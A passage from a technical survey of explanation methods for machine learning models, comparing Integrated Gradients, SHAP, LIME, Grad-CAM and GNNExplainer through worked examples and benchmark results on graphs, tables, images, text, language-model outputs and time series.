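PaGE-Link had an advantage because its loss rewards the same kind of path that was planted in the data. GNNExplainer's score of 0.829 is respectable for a method without that advantage.

In a survey, people also compared explanations of 100 predictions from the citation network and picked which of the three methods best explained why the model expected the author to like the paper. They chose PaGE-Link in 78.79% of 340 answers. In one example, its path ran from an author through a co-author to the recommended paper, while the other methods returned edges that were harder to interpret. Respondents could judge how convincing an explanation was, but they couldn't see whether the model had used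 it.

### Family trees with known explanations

Explanations are easier to test on family relations because simple rules can generate the facts. *A Simplified Benchmark for Non-ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction* (Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue, 2021) introduces two datasets about royal families in which every fact to explain has exactly one correct explanation. The explanation for "X is Y's spouse" is "Y is X's spouse." Explaining a grandparent link takes two facts. For example, Anne of Austria is Princess Marie Anne's grandparent because Louis XIV is the princess's parent and Anne is his parent.

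Halliwell and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with ExplaiNE, which measures how the predicted probability of a link changes when a neighbouring link is weakened or removed. Precision is the share of returned facts that belong to the correct explanation, and recall is the share of facts in the correct explanation that the method returned.

| Relation | GNNExplainer: precision | GNNExplainer: recall | ExplaiNE: precision | ExplaiNE: recall |
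|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 0.656 | 1.0 | 0.754 | 0.571 |
| Successor | 0.182 | 1.0 | 0.319 | 0.317 |
| Predecessor | 0.182 | 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.365 |
| Grandparent | 0.067 | 1.0 | 0.101 | 0.135 |

GNNExplainer always found the correct facts, but it mixed them with wrong ones in sets that averaged up to 20 facts. A stricter cut-off might have raised its precision but lowered its recall. ExplaiNE returned fewer wrong facts but often missed the right one. To explain one marriage, for example, it picked the same woman's marriage to another man.

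Because many facts have more than one good explanation, *A Simplified Benchmark for Ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction* introduces a larger dataset on French royalty, with 3 to 9 possible explanations per relation. In total, 42 people scored how intuitive each explanation was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between a method's explanation and the closest correct one averaged only 0.174 for ExplaiNE and 0.110 for GNNExplainer. ExplaiNE scored higher on all six relations.

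As with the planted houses, the network may not use the explanation that counts as correct. The RGCN classified only 70% to 81% of facts correctly on the three full datasets, so some of the explainers' apparent errors may accurately describe a faulty model. The same problem affects *Controllable Edge-Type-Specific Interpretation in Multi-Relational Graph Neural Networks for Drug Response Prediction* (2024), whose reference explanations assume, for instance, that a response to one drug or cell line carries over to a similar one.

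### TxGNN and its medical users

TxGNN ranks existing drugs as possible treatments for 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug. Huang, Chandak and colleagues trained it on a medical knowledge graph with about 8 million edges of 29 types (*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, 2024). The model passes messages separately for each relation and scores drug–disease pairs with DistMult.

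TxGNN explains its predicted links between drugs and diseases with GraphMask, not GNNExplainer. GraphMask trains small networks to identify, for every edge in every layer, whether the model needs the message sent along that edge. A learned vector replaces each dropped message, and training drops as many messages as possible while keeping predictions close to the originals. TxGNN then shows the remaining edges as paths between the drug and the disease.

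Huang and colleagues tested the mask by running the model on only the edges with weights above 0.5, which made up 14.9% of the graph. The model's accuracy, on a measure where 1 is perfect, hardly changed, from 0.890 to 0.886. With only the other 85.1% of edges, it fell to 0.628. This is good evidence that the mask separates useful edges from the rest. But 14.9% of the graph is about 1.2 million edges, so the test doesn't establish that the few edges in a displayed path were enough for that prediction.

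In a pilot study, five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two people with a pharmacy background each judged 16 predictions, some with paths and some with only the model's prediction and confidence. Paths raised the participants' accuracy by 46% and their confidence by 49%, but participants took longer to decide. Eleven of the 12 found the predictions and explanations valuable, and 8 said they wouldn't rely on the predictions without explanations.

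These results are encouraging but fragile. The p-value for accuracy was 0.044, with no correction for testing several outcomes. Twelve of the 16 predictions were correct, so paths could have raised accuracy just by making people more willing to agree with the predictions. Four wrong predictions are too few to establish whether paths help experts reject a bad one, which probably matters most in practice.

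The case studies have a similar weakness, because in a graph this large a determined reader could probably find a plausible explanation for many wrong predictions too. For a rare disorder of water balance, TxGNN suggested amyl nitrite, with a path from the disease through the gene AVPR2, congestive heart failure and the gene NPR1 to the drug. The researchers found medical literature that made this plausible. Another path linked tretinoin to Ehlers-Danlos syndrome partly through albumin. Albumin carries many different drugs in the blood, so that link is weak evidence for tretinoin in particular.

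### Paths or subgraphs as evidence

Paths are easier for an expert to use than a loose set of edges. The expert can look up each step and test the mechanism that the whole path suggests. An expert who knows that D doesn't reach the tissue where P acts can reject the path at once.

But most relational networks don't compute scores along paths. An RGCN computes the representations of D and S separately and compares them only at the end, so any fact near either one can affect the score. Suppose D causes a rash that no other drug in the graph causes. PaGE-Link removes the rash because no path from D to S can pass through it, yet its message still changes D's representation. A subgraph can include such a fact. A subgraph is therefore a better starting point for checking what the model relies on, while a path is better for deciding what to investigate in the laboratory. A user can test whether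 the model relies on a path by deleting the path's edges and running the model again. If the score barely changes, the path doesn't explain the prediction and is at most a hypothesis about the disease.

Paths fit more naturally with networks that score a candidate by combining information along the routes leading to it. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) addresses such path-reasoning networks. It tests an explanation by giving the network only a fixed number of selected edges and checking how highly the true answer still ranks. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction would score badly on this test, because its edges lead the model to the wrong answer.

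Researchers haven't agreed on how to test explanations of predicted links or what form the explanations should take. *LinkLogic* (2024) describes its benchmark of family relations as the first for explaining such predictions, although Halliwell and colleagues had published one three years earlier. *Hakken* (2026), a paper on predicting future discoveries, cites explainers based on subgraphs, paths and changes to the training data.

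Other methods explain links with general rules. *eXpath* (2024) uses rules in which a path implies a direct link, such as "if a drug inhibits a protein associated with a disease, it treats the disease". An expert can check how often such a rule holds elsewhere in the graph. *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2023) cautions that such rules capture regularities that the model preserves, not causes. For example, the rule about proteins might hold in the graph largely because companies choose which drugs to test on a disease by looking at its proteins.

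## The five outputs side by side

A workshop with 1 bicycle frame and 3 pairs of wheels can build min(1, 3) = 1 bicycle. Sundararajan and colleagues used this function, f = min(x₁, x₂), with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), to compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley values. The function is simple enough to work through by hand, and the methods that apply to it give different answers.

### One function, three answers

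On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the workshop always has fewer frames than pairs of wheels, so the gradient is 1 for frames and 0 for wheels. Integrated Gradients therefore gives 1 · 1 = 1 to frames and 3 · 0 = 0 to wheels.

Neither the frame nor the wheels alone make a bicycle, so whichever part is added last contributes the whole bicycle. Each part comes last in one of the two possible orders, so its Shapley value is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. SHAP returns these values if its background data consist only of the empty workshop.

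For a LIME-style fit, let "off" mean that the workshop has none of a part, and halve a copy's weight for each missing part. The score treats the two parts alike, so both get the same weight b. With an intercept c and no penalty, the fit minimizes

(c + 2b − 1)² + 2 · ½ · (c + b)² + ¼ · c²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 9c/4 + 3b = 1 and 3c + 5b = 2, so b = 2/3 and c = −4/9.

| Parts present | Model | Sample weight | Surrogate |
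|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 | 8/9 |
| frame only | 0 | 1/2 | 2/9 |
| wheels only | 0 | 1/2 | 2/9 |
| neither | 0 | 1/4 | −4/9 |

Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) somewhat subjective, but it is easier once the user has a question. A manager who wants to know which part is in short supply needs (1, 0), because another frame would allow a second bicycle and more wheels would not. Two suppliers splitting the price of the bicycle have a good reason to choose (1/2, 1/2), because neither delivery was worth anything without the other.

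LIME's (2/3, 2/3) is less natural. These are the coefficients of the weighted sum that best predicts the output when parts are missing, given these sample weights. If each missing part multiplies the sample weight by w instead of 1/2, both parts get 1/(1 + w). This equals 1/2 when all copies count equally, and as w approaches zero it approaches 1, the number of bicycles lost by taking away either part.

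The disagreement also depends on the baseline. If we compare the workshop with one that has 2 frames and 2 pairs of wheels, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give −1 to frames and 0 to wheels.

### Corners and paths

*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that Shapley values with a single baseline depend only on the scores of inputs that mix the baseline's values with the explained input's values. With two features there are four such inputs, the corners of a rectangle. The functions x₁·x₂/3 and min(x₁, x₂) have the same scores at all four corners, so SHAP and LIME can't distinguish them here. Integrated Gradients can, because it also uses points between the baseline and the explained input. It gives (1/2, 1/2) for the product and (1, 0) for the minimum.

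However, because Integrated Gradients uses the path, increasing a feature can lower its attribution. If the workshop has 3 pairs of wheels and its frames increase from 2 to 4, the Integrated Gradients attribution of frames drops from 2 to 0, because there are now fewer pairs of wheels than frames. The Shapley value of frames rises from 1 to 1.5. Integrated Gradients therefore violates what Sundararajan and Najmi call demand monotonicity, which requires that increasing a feature not lower its attribution if more of that feature never lowers the score.

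Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality, which means that if the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to the features' values. Suppose we fill a one-litre bottle from two jugs holding 1 and 3 litres. Integrated Gradients attributes 0.25 litres to the first jug and 0.75 to the second, while Shapley values give each 0.5 because either jug could fill the bottle alone. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists demand monotonicity for Shapley values with a baseline and proportionality for Integrated Gradients, but otherwise lists the same properties for both methods.

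### Why two methods can't take the function

Grad-CAM needs a layer whose activations form a grid, and min(x₁, x₂) has no layers. Captum's *API Reference* lists Grad-CAM under layer attribution, separately from Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP. Writing the function as a small network doesn't solve the problem. Both x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) equal the minimum. But multiplying the hidden unit by its gradient gives 0 in the first network and −2 in the second, and neither number is an attribution for frames or wheels.

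GNNExplainer needs a network that passes messages along edges, and the original function has no edges. We could build a new model in which a frame node and a wheel node send the numbers 1 and 3 to a workshop node, which takes the smaller one. With edge weights a and b, its score would be min(a, 3b). Ignoring the entropy penalty, the smallest weights that keep the score at 1 are a = 1 and b = 1/3. The weight of 1/3 means a third of the wheels' message is enough. It isn't the wheels' share of the bicycle, since the score falls to 0 without that edge.

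### What each method returns

| Method | What gets a number | Array shape | Range and sign | Units | Sum | Repeated runs | Usual picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Cell of a layer's grid | Layer's grid, e.g. 14 × 14 | 0 or more | Score | No fixed total in general | Agree | Colours over the image |
| Integrated Gradients | Input value | Same as input, e.g. 3 × 224 × 224 | Positive or negative | Score | Score minus baseline's score | Agree | Pixel map or coloured words |
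| LIME | Word, superpixel or column | Up to K weights, plus an intercept | Positive or negative | Score, often a probability | With the intercept, the surrogate's prediction | Can differ | Bar chart or highlighted patches |
| SHAP | Feature | Inputs × features | Positive or negative | Score, often log-odds | Score minus average score | Tree SHAP agrees, Kernel SHAP can differ | Waterfall or beeswarm chart |
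| GNNExplainer | Edge, node or node feature | One per edge, and up to nodes × features | 0 to 1, no sign | None | No fixed total | Can differ | Subgraph |

The table describes the original methods with fixed settings, including the layer for Grad-CAM and the baseline for Integrated Gradients. Fixing the random seed also makes repeated runs of LIME, Kernel SHAP and GNNExplainer agree, but a different seed could still give a different result.

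### Which numbers can you add or compare?

Attributions from Integrated Gradients and SHAP can be added within one prediction. In Captum's documentation, for example, Integrated Gradients returns −0.59, −1.55 and −1.01 for the three inputs of a small model. They add up to −3.15, so the score is 3.15 lower than the baseline's, and the first two inputs account for −2.14 of that. Converting attributions to percentages can be misleading when they have opposite signs. If two attributions are +5 and −4, the total is +1, and the positive one is 500% of the total.

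The SHAP values of a group of features can also add up to a different number than the group would get as a single feature. Suppose a bicycle needs a saddle too, and the workshop has 1 frame, 3 pairs of wheels and 5 saddles. Each kind of part gets 1/3, so wheels and saddles together get 2/3. But if we count them as one feature, "other parts", they get only 1/2. Anyone comparing a model's "financial" and "personal" features should therefore decide on the groups before computing the values. Integrated Gradients doesn't have this problem, because all features move together along the path however we group them.

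Grad-CAM colours can't be compared between images if each heatmap was rescaled to its own maximum. They still show which parts of a single image have higher values. The raw grids allow comparison between images, but only for the same network, layer and class.

LIME's weights are also hard to compare across predictions, because LIME fits a separate surrogate model to each one. A weight of 0.2 from a surrogate that fits well is better evidence of a feature's influence than a weight of 0.4 from one that fits badly. For images, the patches also differ between predictions, so a larger weight may only reflect a larger patch.

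GNNExplainer's weights can support a rough ranking within one graph if several runs agree on it, but readers can infer too much from the software's charts. PyTorch Geometric draws a bar chart of node features by adding each feature's weights over all nodes, so a feature with small weights on many nodes can get a longer bar than one with large weights on a few. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.3 on each of 20 atoms gets a bar of length 6, while one with 0.9 on two atoms and zero elsewhere gets 1.8.

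PyTorch Geometric can train GNNExplainer's mask to preserve either the model's prediction or the correct label. When the prediction is wrong, these two targets differ, so a reader needs to know which one was used.

### Removal-based explanation

Covert and colleagues describe the 26 removal-based methods by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarize the results. In the bicycle example, we removed parts by setting their number to zero and measured how many bicycles the workshop could build. SHAP and LIME differed only in how they summarized the results.

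Covert and colleagues show that LIME's regression can produce several other summaries if the user changes the sample weights and drops the penalty. For the workshop with frames, wheels and saddles, the results are:

| Copies that count in the regression | What each weight measures | Each part gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input and copies missing one part | Loss from removing the part | 1 | 3 |
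| Empty input and copies with one part | Gain from adding the part to nothing | 0 | 0 |
| All copies, equally | Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| All copies, with Kernel SHAP's weights | Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 |

The Banzhaf value is the average effect of adding a feature, with every set of other features counting equally. The features' values don't add up to the score, but if two features are merged, the merged feature gets the sum of their separate values. Here, wheels and saddles get 1/4 each, and 1/2 as one feature. Covert and colleagues prefer Shapley values as the most complete summary, but they accept that the choice between adding up to the score and adding up when features are merged may depend on the use.

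An attribution method can explain the model's error instead of its prediction. Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 0.8 for someone who repaid the loan. A feature that raised the predicted risk has a positive SHAP value for the prediction, but it made the prediction worse, so a method that explains the error shows it as harmful.

Separating the choices also exposes a flaw in how LIME handles tabular data. When it switches off "age over 50" for a 60-year-old, it always replaces the age with one from another bin, so the new value still carries information about the real one. Covert and colleagues argue that such a feature isn't fully removed.

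They also argue for the conditional sampling discussed in the SHAP section, reasoning that a prediction from some of the features should be a valid estimate given only those features. They prove that, for a given data distribution, only conditional sampling makes all such estimates consistent with the laws of probability. This argument matters more for describing the data than for describing the model.

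The framework doesn't cover Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM, because neither measures how the model's score changes when groups of features are removed. GNNExplainer isn't among the 26 methods either, but it resembles several that search for a small set of features that preserves the prediction. Some of these replace the yes-or-no choice about each feature with a mask value between 0 and 1. Covert and colleagues warn that such methods may keep only one of several correlated features. GNNExplainer has a similar weakness when either of two edges is enough to preserve the prediction.

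### Local function approximation

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes eight methods, including Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP, as ways of fitting a weighted sum to the model. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, the set of altered inputs on which the sum should match the model, and in how they measure error. LIME and Kernel SHAP use copies of the input with features switched off, and measure the squared difference between the model's score and the sum's. Integrated Gradients uses scaled-down copies of the input and measures the squared difference between the gradients of the model and the sum.

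We can score the three answers for the bicycle function by both standards. For the gradients, we measure each part as a fraction of its amount in the input, so that the weights equal the attributions.

| Weighted sum | Error on the four copies, with LIME's weights | Gradient error along the path |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Shapley values (1/2, 1/2) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
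| LIME (2/3, 2/3), intercept −4/9 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

LIME ranks first by its own standard and last by that of Integrated Gradients. The table also shows that "approximating the model" is a loose description of Integrated Gradients. Along the path, any two weights that add up to 1, such as (1/2, 1/2) or (1, 0), predict the number of bicycles equally well. Only the gradients single out (1, 0), because they depend on the score just beside the path.

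Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Every weighted sum has a largest error over all inputs, and d is the smallest value that error can take. For any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d. In the proof, this second neighbourhood is the line from the explained input to the input where the explanation is most wrong, and the error there is at least d.

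If the model is itself a weighted sum, d is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. For the bicycle function, d is positive because every weighted sum with an intercept is off by at least 1/4 on at least one of the four copies. The theorem doesn't show that all methods are equally good, because the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may contain only inputs that no user cares about.

As a result, the method that did best in their experiments depended on how they changed the features. They explained 100 predictions of a small network that estimates life expectancy from 20 features of a country, then changed the features that each method ranked as least important. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best.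 Covert and colleagues found a similar reversal on 100 handwritten digits. They removed the most important pixels first and measured the model's error, so a higher score is better. When the test replaced removed pixels with zeros, Shapley values computed with zeros scored 10.3, and those computed with a separate network trained to handle missing pixels scored 4.4. When the test used that separate network instead, the scores were 0.5 and 3.2, respectively.

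In the life-expectancy experiment, LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients also gave similar attributions, but they may agree less on more complex models. A linear regression predicted life expectancy almost as well as the network did, with a mean squared error of 0.000098 against 0.000082, so the network was probably close to linear. On a linear model with a zero baseline, the three methods agree exactly, except for any difference caused by a penalty in LIME.

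Han and colleagues suggest choosing between methods by checking whether the explanation of a weighted-sum model returns the model's coefficients. For continuous inputs, plain gradients pass this test, but LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail because they return each coefficient multiplied by the input. Han and colleagues therefore recommend plain gradients, SmoothGrad or a version of Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication for continuous data. The test favours methods that measure how much the output changes with each input over methods that measure how much each input contributes to the output. In the investment example from the introduction, a method that returns how many dollars each investment accounts for would fail.

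Han and colleagues leave Grad-CAM out of the scheme because they count it among methods whose output doesn't depend on the model. That seems too strong, since Grad-CAM's maps change when the network's weights are randomized. A simpler reason to leave it out is that its numbers belong to cells of an internal layer, so they aren't the weights of a function of the input. GNNExplainer doesn't fit the scheme either, because it looks for a reduced input that preserves one prediction, and its mask doesn't predict the score of any other input.

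Even a good approximation may reveal little about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how many possible models an explanation rules out for someone who already knows the prediction. It finds that common methods are uninformative unless the user can make assumptions about the model, such as that it is simple or robust. With the bicycle function, a user who sees a score of 1 and the attributions (1, 0) from Integrated Gradients can't tell whether the model is min(x₁, x₂) or just x₁. Running the model again with x₂ set to zero would show which it is, because the score would fall to 0 for the minimum and stay at 1 for x₁.

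## Which method suits which kind of data

Only three of the five methods apply to the bicycle function. A real model's data and architecture also rule out some methods, so only the remaining ones can be compared on the quality of their explanations.

### Tables

Gradient methods fail on decision trees. Suppose a tree returns 0.8 for people over 50 and 0.2 for everyone else. For a 60-year-old, a slightly higher or lower age still gives 0.8, so the gradient is zero. It is zero at every other age too, except 50, where the score jumps and has no gradient. Integrated Gradients with a baseline age of 30 averages these zeros and gives age an attribution of 0, although the score rose by 0.6. This doesn't contradict completeness, which Sundararajan and colleagues state only for continuous scores. A random forest combines many trees, so its steps are smaller, but the score is still flat between them.

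Generalized Integrated Gradients, described in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020), credits each jump to the feature whose threshold the path crosses. In the example, age gets the full 0.6. If the path crosses several features' thresholds at once, the method divides the jump using Shapley values. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) finds little novelty in this approach and recommends Shapley values with a single baseline for tree models. In its limited simulations, the differences between Shapley values and Integrated Gradients weren't large.

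Tree SHAP is the natural first choice for tree models because it is exact and fast. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) reports that Tree SHAP explains predictions of models with thousands of trees and hundreds of inputs in a fraction of a second. It also reports that the importance scores in common tree software can rank a feature above another that affects the output more.

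Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP all work on neural networks that take table rows as input. Ten columns give only 1,024 combinations of present and absent features, so Kernel SHAP can try them all. A categorical column such as "region" is usually encoded as several columns of zeros and ones. With Integrated Gradients, the path from one region to another then passes through inputs that are part one region and part the other, so the user should at least add up the attributions of these columns. Kernel SHAP can switch all the region columns together.

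### Images

For images, the choice of method depends mostly on the size of the evidence. A dog fills many cells of Grad-CAM's grid, so the heatmap can show whether the network used the dog or the sofa behind it. A retinal lesion five pixels wide can fit inside one cell, and only a pixel-level method such as Integrated Gradients could trace its outline. For large objects, pixel scores are often too scattered to read. Summing them within each superpixel gives one number per region and preserves the total.

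LIME and Kernel SHAP need superpixels to keep the number of network runs manageable on images. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for a 100 by 100 pixel image, adding the pixels in one random order takes 10,000 runs, and Shapley values average over many orders. With 50 superpixels, one order takes 50 runs. Superpixels are therefore the best option when the user can't get gradients, though the explanation depends on how the software divides the image.

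Grad-CAM also works on vision transformers if the user picks a layer whose patch tokens affect the score.

### Text classifiers

A text classifier returns a score, so LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all apply. On HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, *DMDIntel* (2026) found that masking the words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy. But the method often highlighted a few toxic keywords and missed words whose importance depended on context.

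One number per word also can't represent a double negative. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that includes "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words gave positive attributions to both "never" and "fails", which suggests that each word is praise, but hiding "never" turned the prediction negative.

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) looks for groups of words that jointly affect a model's score. It writes the score as a sum of terms, one per group. Each term has a fixed size, and its sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the group's words are missing. Suppose the score is 1 when "never" and "fails" are both present or both missing, and −1 when only one is present. A single term of size 1 for the pair reproduces all four cases, while the Shapley values of both words would be 0.

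### The score when the output is text

An attribution method needs a single number to explain, but a chatbot returns many tokens. The usual solution is to keep the original response fixed and measure how probable it remains when the prompt changes. Captum does this by adding up the log-probability of each token in the response, given the prompt and the response tokens before it (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*).

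Suppose a response has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. Its log-probability is ln 0.5 + ln 0.2 = −2.30. If replacing a city's name in the prompt lowers the first probability to 0.25, the total falls to −3.00, so the city gets an attribution of 0.69. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the average log-probability per token instead, which gives an attribution of 0.35 and makes long and short responses easier to compare.

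When the response is fixed, its earlier tokens can account for later ones. Once the response contains "Barack", the token "Obama" is probable regardless of the prompt. The prompt then gets almost no credit for "Obama", even if it was the reason the name came up.

A single total can also hide opposite effects on different parts of the response. Miglani and colleagues used a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and computed Shapley values for three hobbies in the response. "Palm Coast" got +1.08 for golf and −0.88 for hiking. "Dave" got +0.47 for golf and −0.45 for cooking, which may reflect a gender stereotype.

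The full output is a matrix with a row for each part of the prompt and a column for each part of the response. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images and computes Shapley values for every token of the response. It reuses the same altered inputs for all tokens, so a longer response doesn't multiply the number of inputs to test.

Some models return text without probabilities. For these models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues generate a new response to each altered prompt and measure its similarity to the original response. One of their measures, BERTScore, uses a separate language model to compare the words of the two texts by meaning. If removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.6, that sentence gets a score of 0.4.

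They recommend log-probabilities where available, because those explanations did well on all three evaluation scores. Yet in a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, significantly more people judged the BERTScore explanations to be more faithful. The participants saw only a highlighted text and its summary, so their answers mostly measure plausibility.

### Grouping words, and the trouble with deleting them

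Tokens are often too small to serve as features. A tokenizer can split "spending" into "sp" and "ending", and an attribution for "sp" means little. Captum lets users choose words, phrases, sentences or larger units as features instead. Miglani and colleagues gave a model a prompt containing four example reviews, and the model classified a new review as "Positive". They treated each example as one feature and computed its attribution for that answer. All four examples made the answer less likely, including an enthusiastic one labelled positive.

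MExGen, a method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues for long prompts, scores sentences first and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. Its version of LIME, C-LIME, uses a fixed number of altered prompts, such as ten, for each unit (a sentence, phrase or word). With ten per unit, scoring the sentences in a document of 40 sentences with 20 words each takes 400 runs. Splitting the top two into words leaves 38 sentences and 40 words, which take another 780 runs. The total is 1,180 runs, compared with 8,000 for scoring all 800 words from the start.

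Deleting words may produce text unlike any in the model's training data. For example, if a prompt says that Dave lives in Palm Coast, Florida, deleting "Palm" puts him in a city called Coast. Replacing the whole name with "Seattle" reads better but puts Seattle in Florida, so Miglani and colleagues suggest changing the city and state together. With a replacement, the attribution measures the effect of Palm Coast compared with Seattle, not the effect of naming a city at all.

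Software can also replace each hidden word with a mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that this is a valid test only if the model saw masked text during training. BERT-style models did, but most chatbots learned by predicting the next token of ordinary text. When such a chatbot's score drops, part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing word. Removing whole sentences is usually safer because the remaining text is still readable.

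### Methods built for language models

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen by removing the highest-ranked parts of the input, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the score changed. A larger change is better. PartitionSHAP is the SHAP library's default for text, and leave-one-out removes one unit at a time.

| Task and model | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
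| News summaries (XSUM), DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| News summaries (XSUM), Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Question answering (SQuAD), Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME did best on all three models, but its lead over PartitionSHAP was wide only on the first. Even leave-one-out beat PartitionSHAP there, so the choice of units probably explains much of that lead. All three models are small and old by current standards.

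ContextCite (2024) also fits a weighted sum, but it predicts the log-odds of the response and keeps only a few sources. According to *Tokengeist* (2026), each explanation takes 64 runs. *Tokengeist* studies conversations with AI agents, where a response may draw on a message that draws on an earlier one. It therefore applies attribution repeatedly to trace the chain back.

SPEX can find interactions among about 1,000 features, but it needs around 20,000 model runs for a 100-feature prompt. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns easily, so ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, fits trees to the model's scores and extracts the important groups from them. About 200 terms were as accurate as the full set.

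Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's scores for masked inputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a sparse weighted sum did. But random masks hide about half of the words, so this shows that ProxySPEX can predict the model's behaviour on fragments, not necessarily on text close to the original prompt. A more convincing result is that removing the features ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those the weighted sum chose.

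Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on a harmless version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the wrong answers to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which is consistent with the model having recognized the familiar puzzle and missed the change.

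HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles. On this dataset, SPEX's groups matched the sentences people had marked as necessary better than the groups from other interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this check because people marked only a list of supporting facts, which can't confirm that the model combined them in the way SPEX reports.

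*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, published by Liaw, Mehta and colleagues in November 2026, describes a faster way to estimate how leaving out each token affects a model's output. Measuring this directly takes one run per token. The algorithm instead treats deletion as gradually reducing a token's influence to zero. One gradient calculation gives a linear estimate for all tokens at once, and further calculations in random directions correct for curvature. The algorithm then measures the effect of actually deleting the few tokens whose estimates are most uncertain.

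The number of calculations depends on the accuracy required, not on the length of the prompt. This guarantee holds only if the curvature terms shrink fast enough. The experiments used a model with one billion parameters, so performance on large models is unknown. Speeding up leave-one-out also doesn't fix its problem with repeated information. If two sentences both contain the answer, deleting either one changes little, so both look unimportant.

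Grad-ELLM adapts Grad-CAM to text. In each chosen layer, it weights the information from every prompt token by a gradient and by a measure of attention, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero. Huang and Chan (2026) introduced it in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* and compared it with Integrated Gradients and other methods on Llama and Mistral models. Grad-ELLM did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept those words and removed others.

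*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) mentions a further problem that affects all methods that attribute a response to documents in the prompt. A model can often produce the same text from what it learned in training. If the prompt contains an article about France and the question asks for the country's capital, deleting the article may hardly affect the answer "Paris". The article then gets a low attribution because the model didn't need it, even though it may support the answer.

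### Time series

Integrated Gradients gives every input value an attribution, so a patient record with 20 measurements per hour over 48 hours gets 960 attributions. According to *TIMING* (2025), the usual baseline for time series is zero. Zero represents an average reading if the data has been rescaled to an average of zero, but in raw heart rate data it would represent a patient with no heartbeat.

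In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on hospital records. They trained three networks for each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes. For about 1,000 samples per task, they removed the features each method rated important and then those it rated unimportant. With a good method, the predicted probability drops a lot in the first case and only a little in the second. The table shows the number of combinations of task and network in which the method on the left did better.

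| Method | Against random | Against LIME | Against Kernel SHAP | Against Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | – (7 of 9) | – | 2 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | – | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Kernel SHAP beat LIME in seven of the nine combinations. Gradient-weighted attention covers only six combinations because it needs a network with attention layers. For those networks, it is a better choice than Integrated Gradients because it ran about 15 times as fast.

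Fan and colleagues' test may understate how well LIME performs, because they gave it only 200 perturbed samples per explanation, far fewer than the LIME library's default of 5,000 for tables. LIME would take under 2 seconds to explain one sample of the mortality task and Kernel SHAP about 8, which is fast enough for a doctor with a question about one patient. Fan and colleagues call both methods computationally infeasible for this kind of data because explaining all 137,778 samples would take an estimated 64 hours with LIME and 300 with Kernel SHAP.

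### Audio

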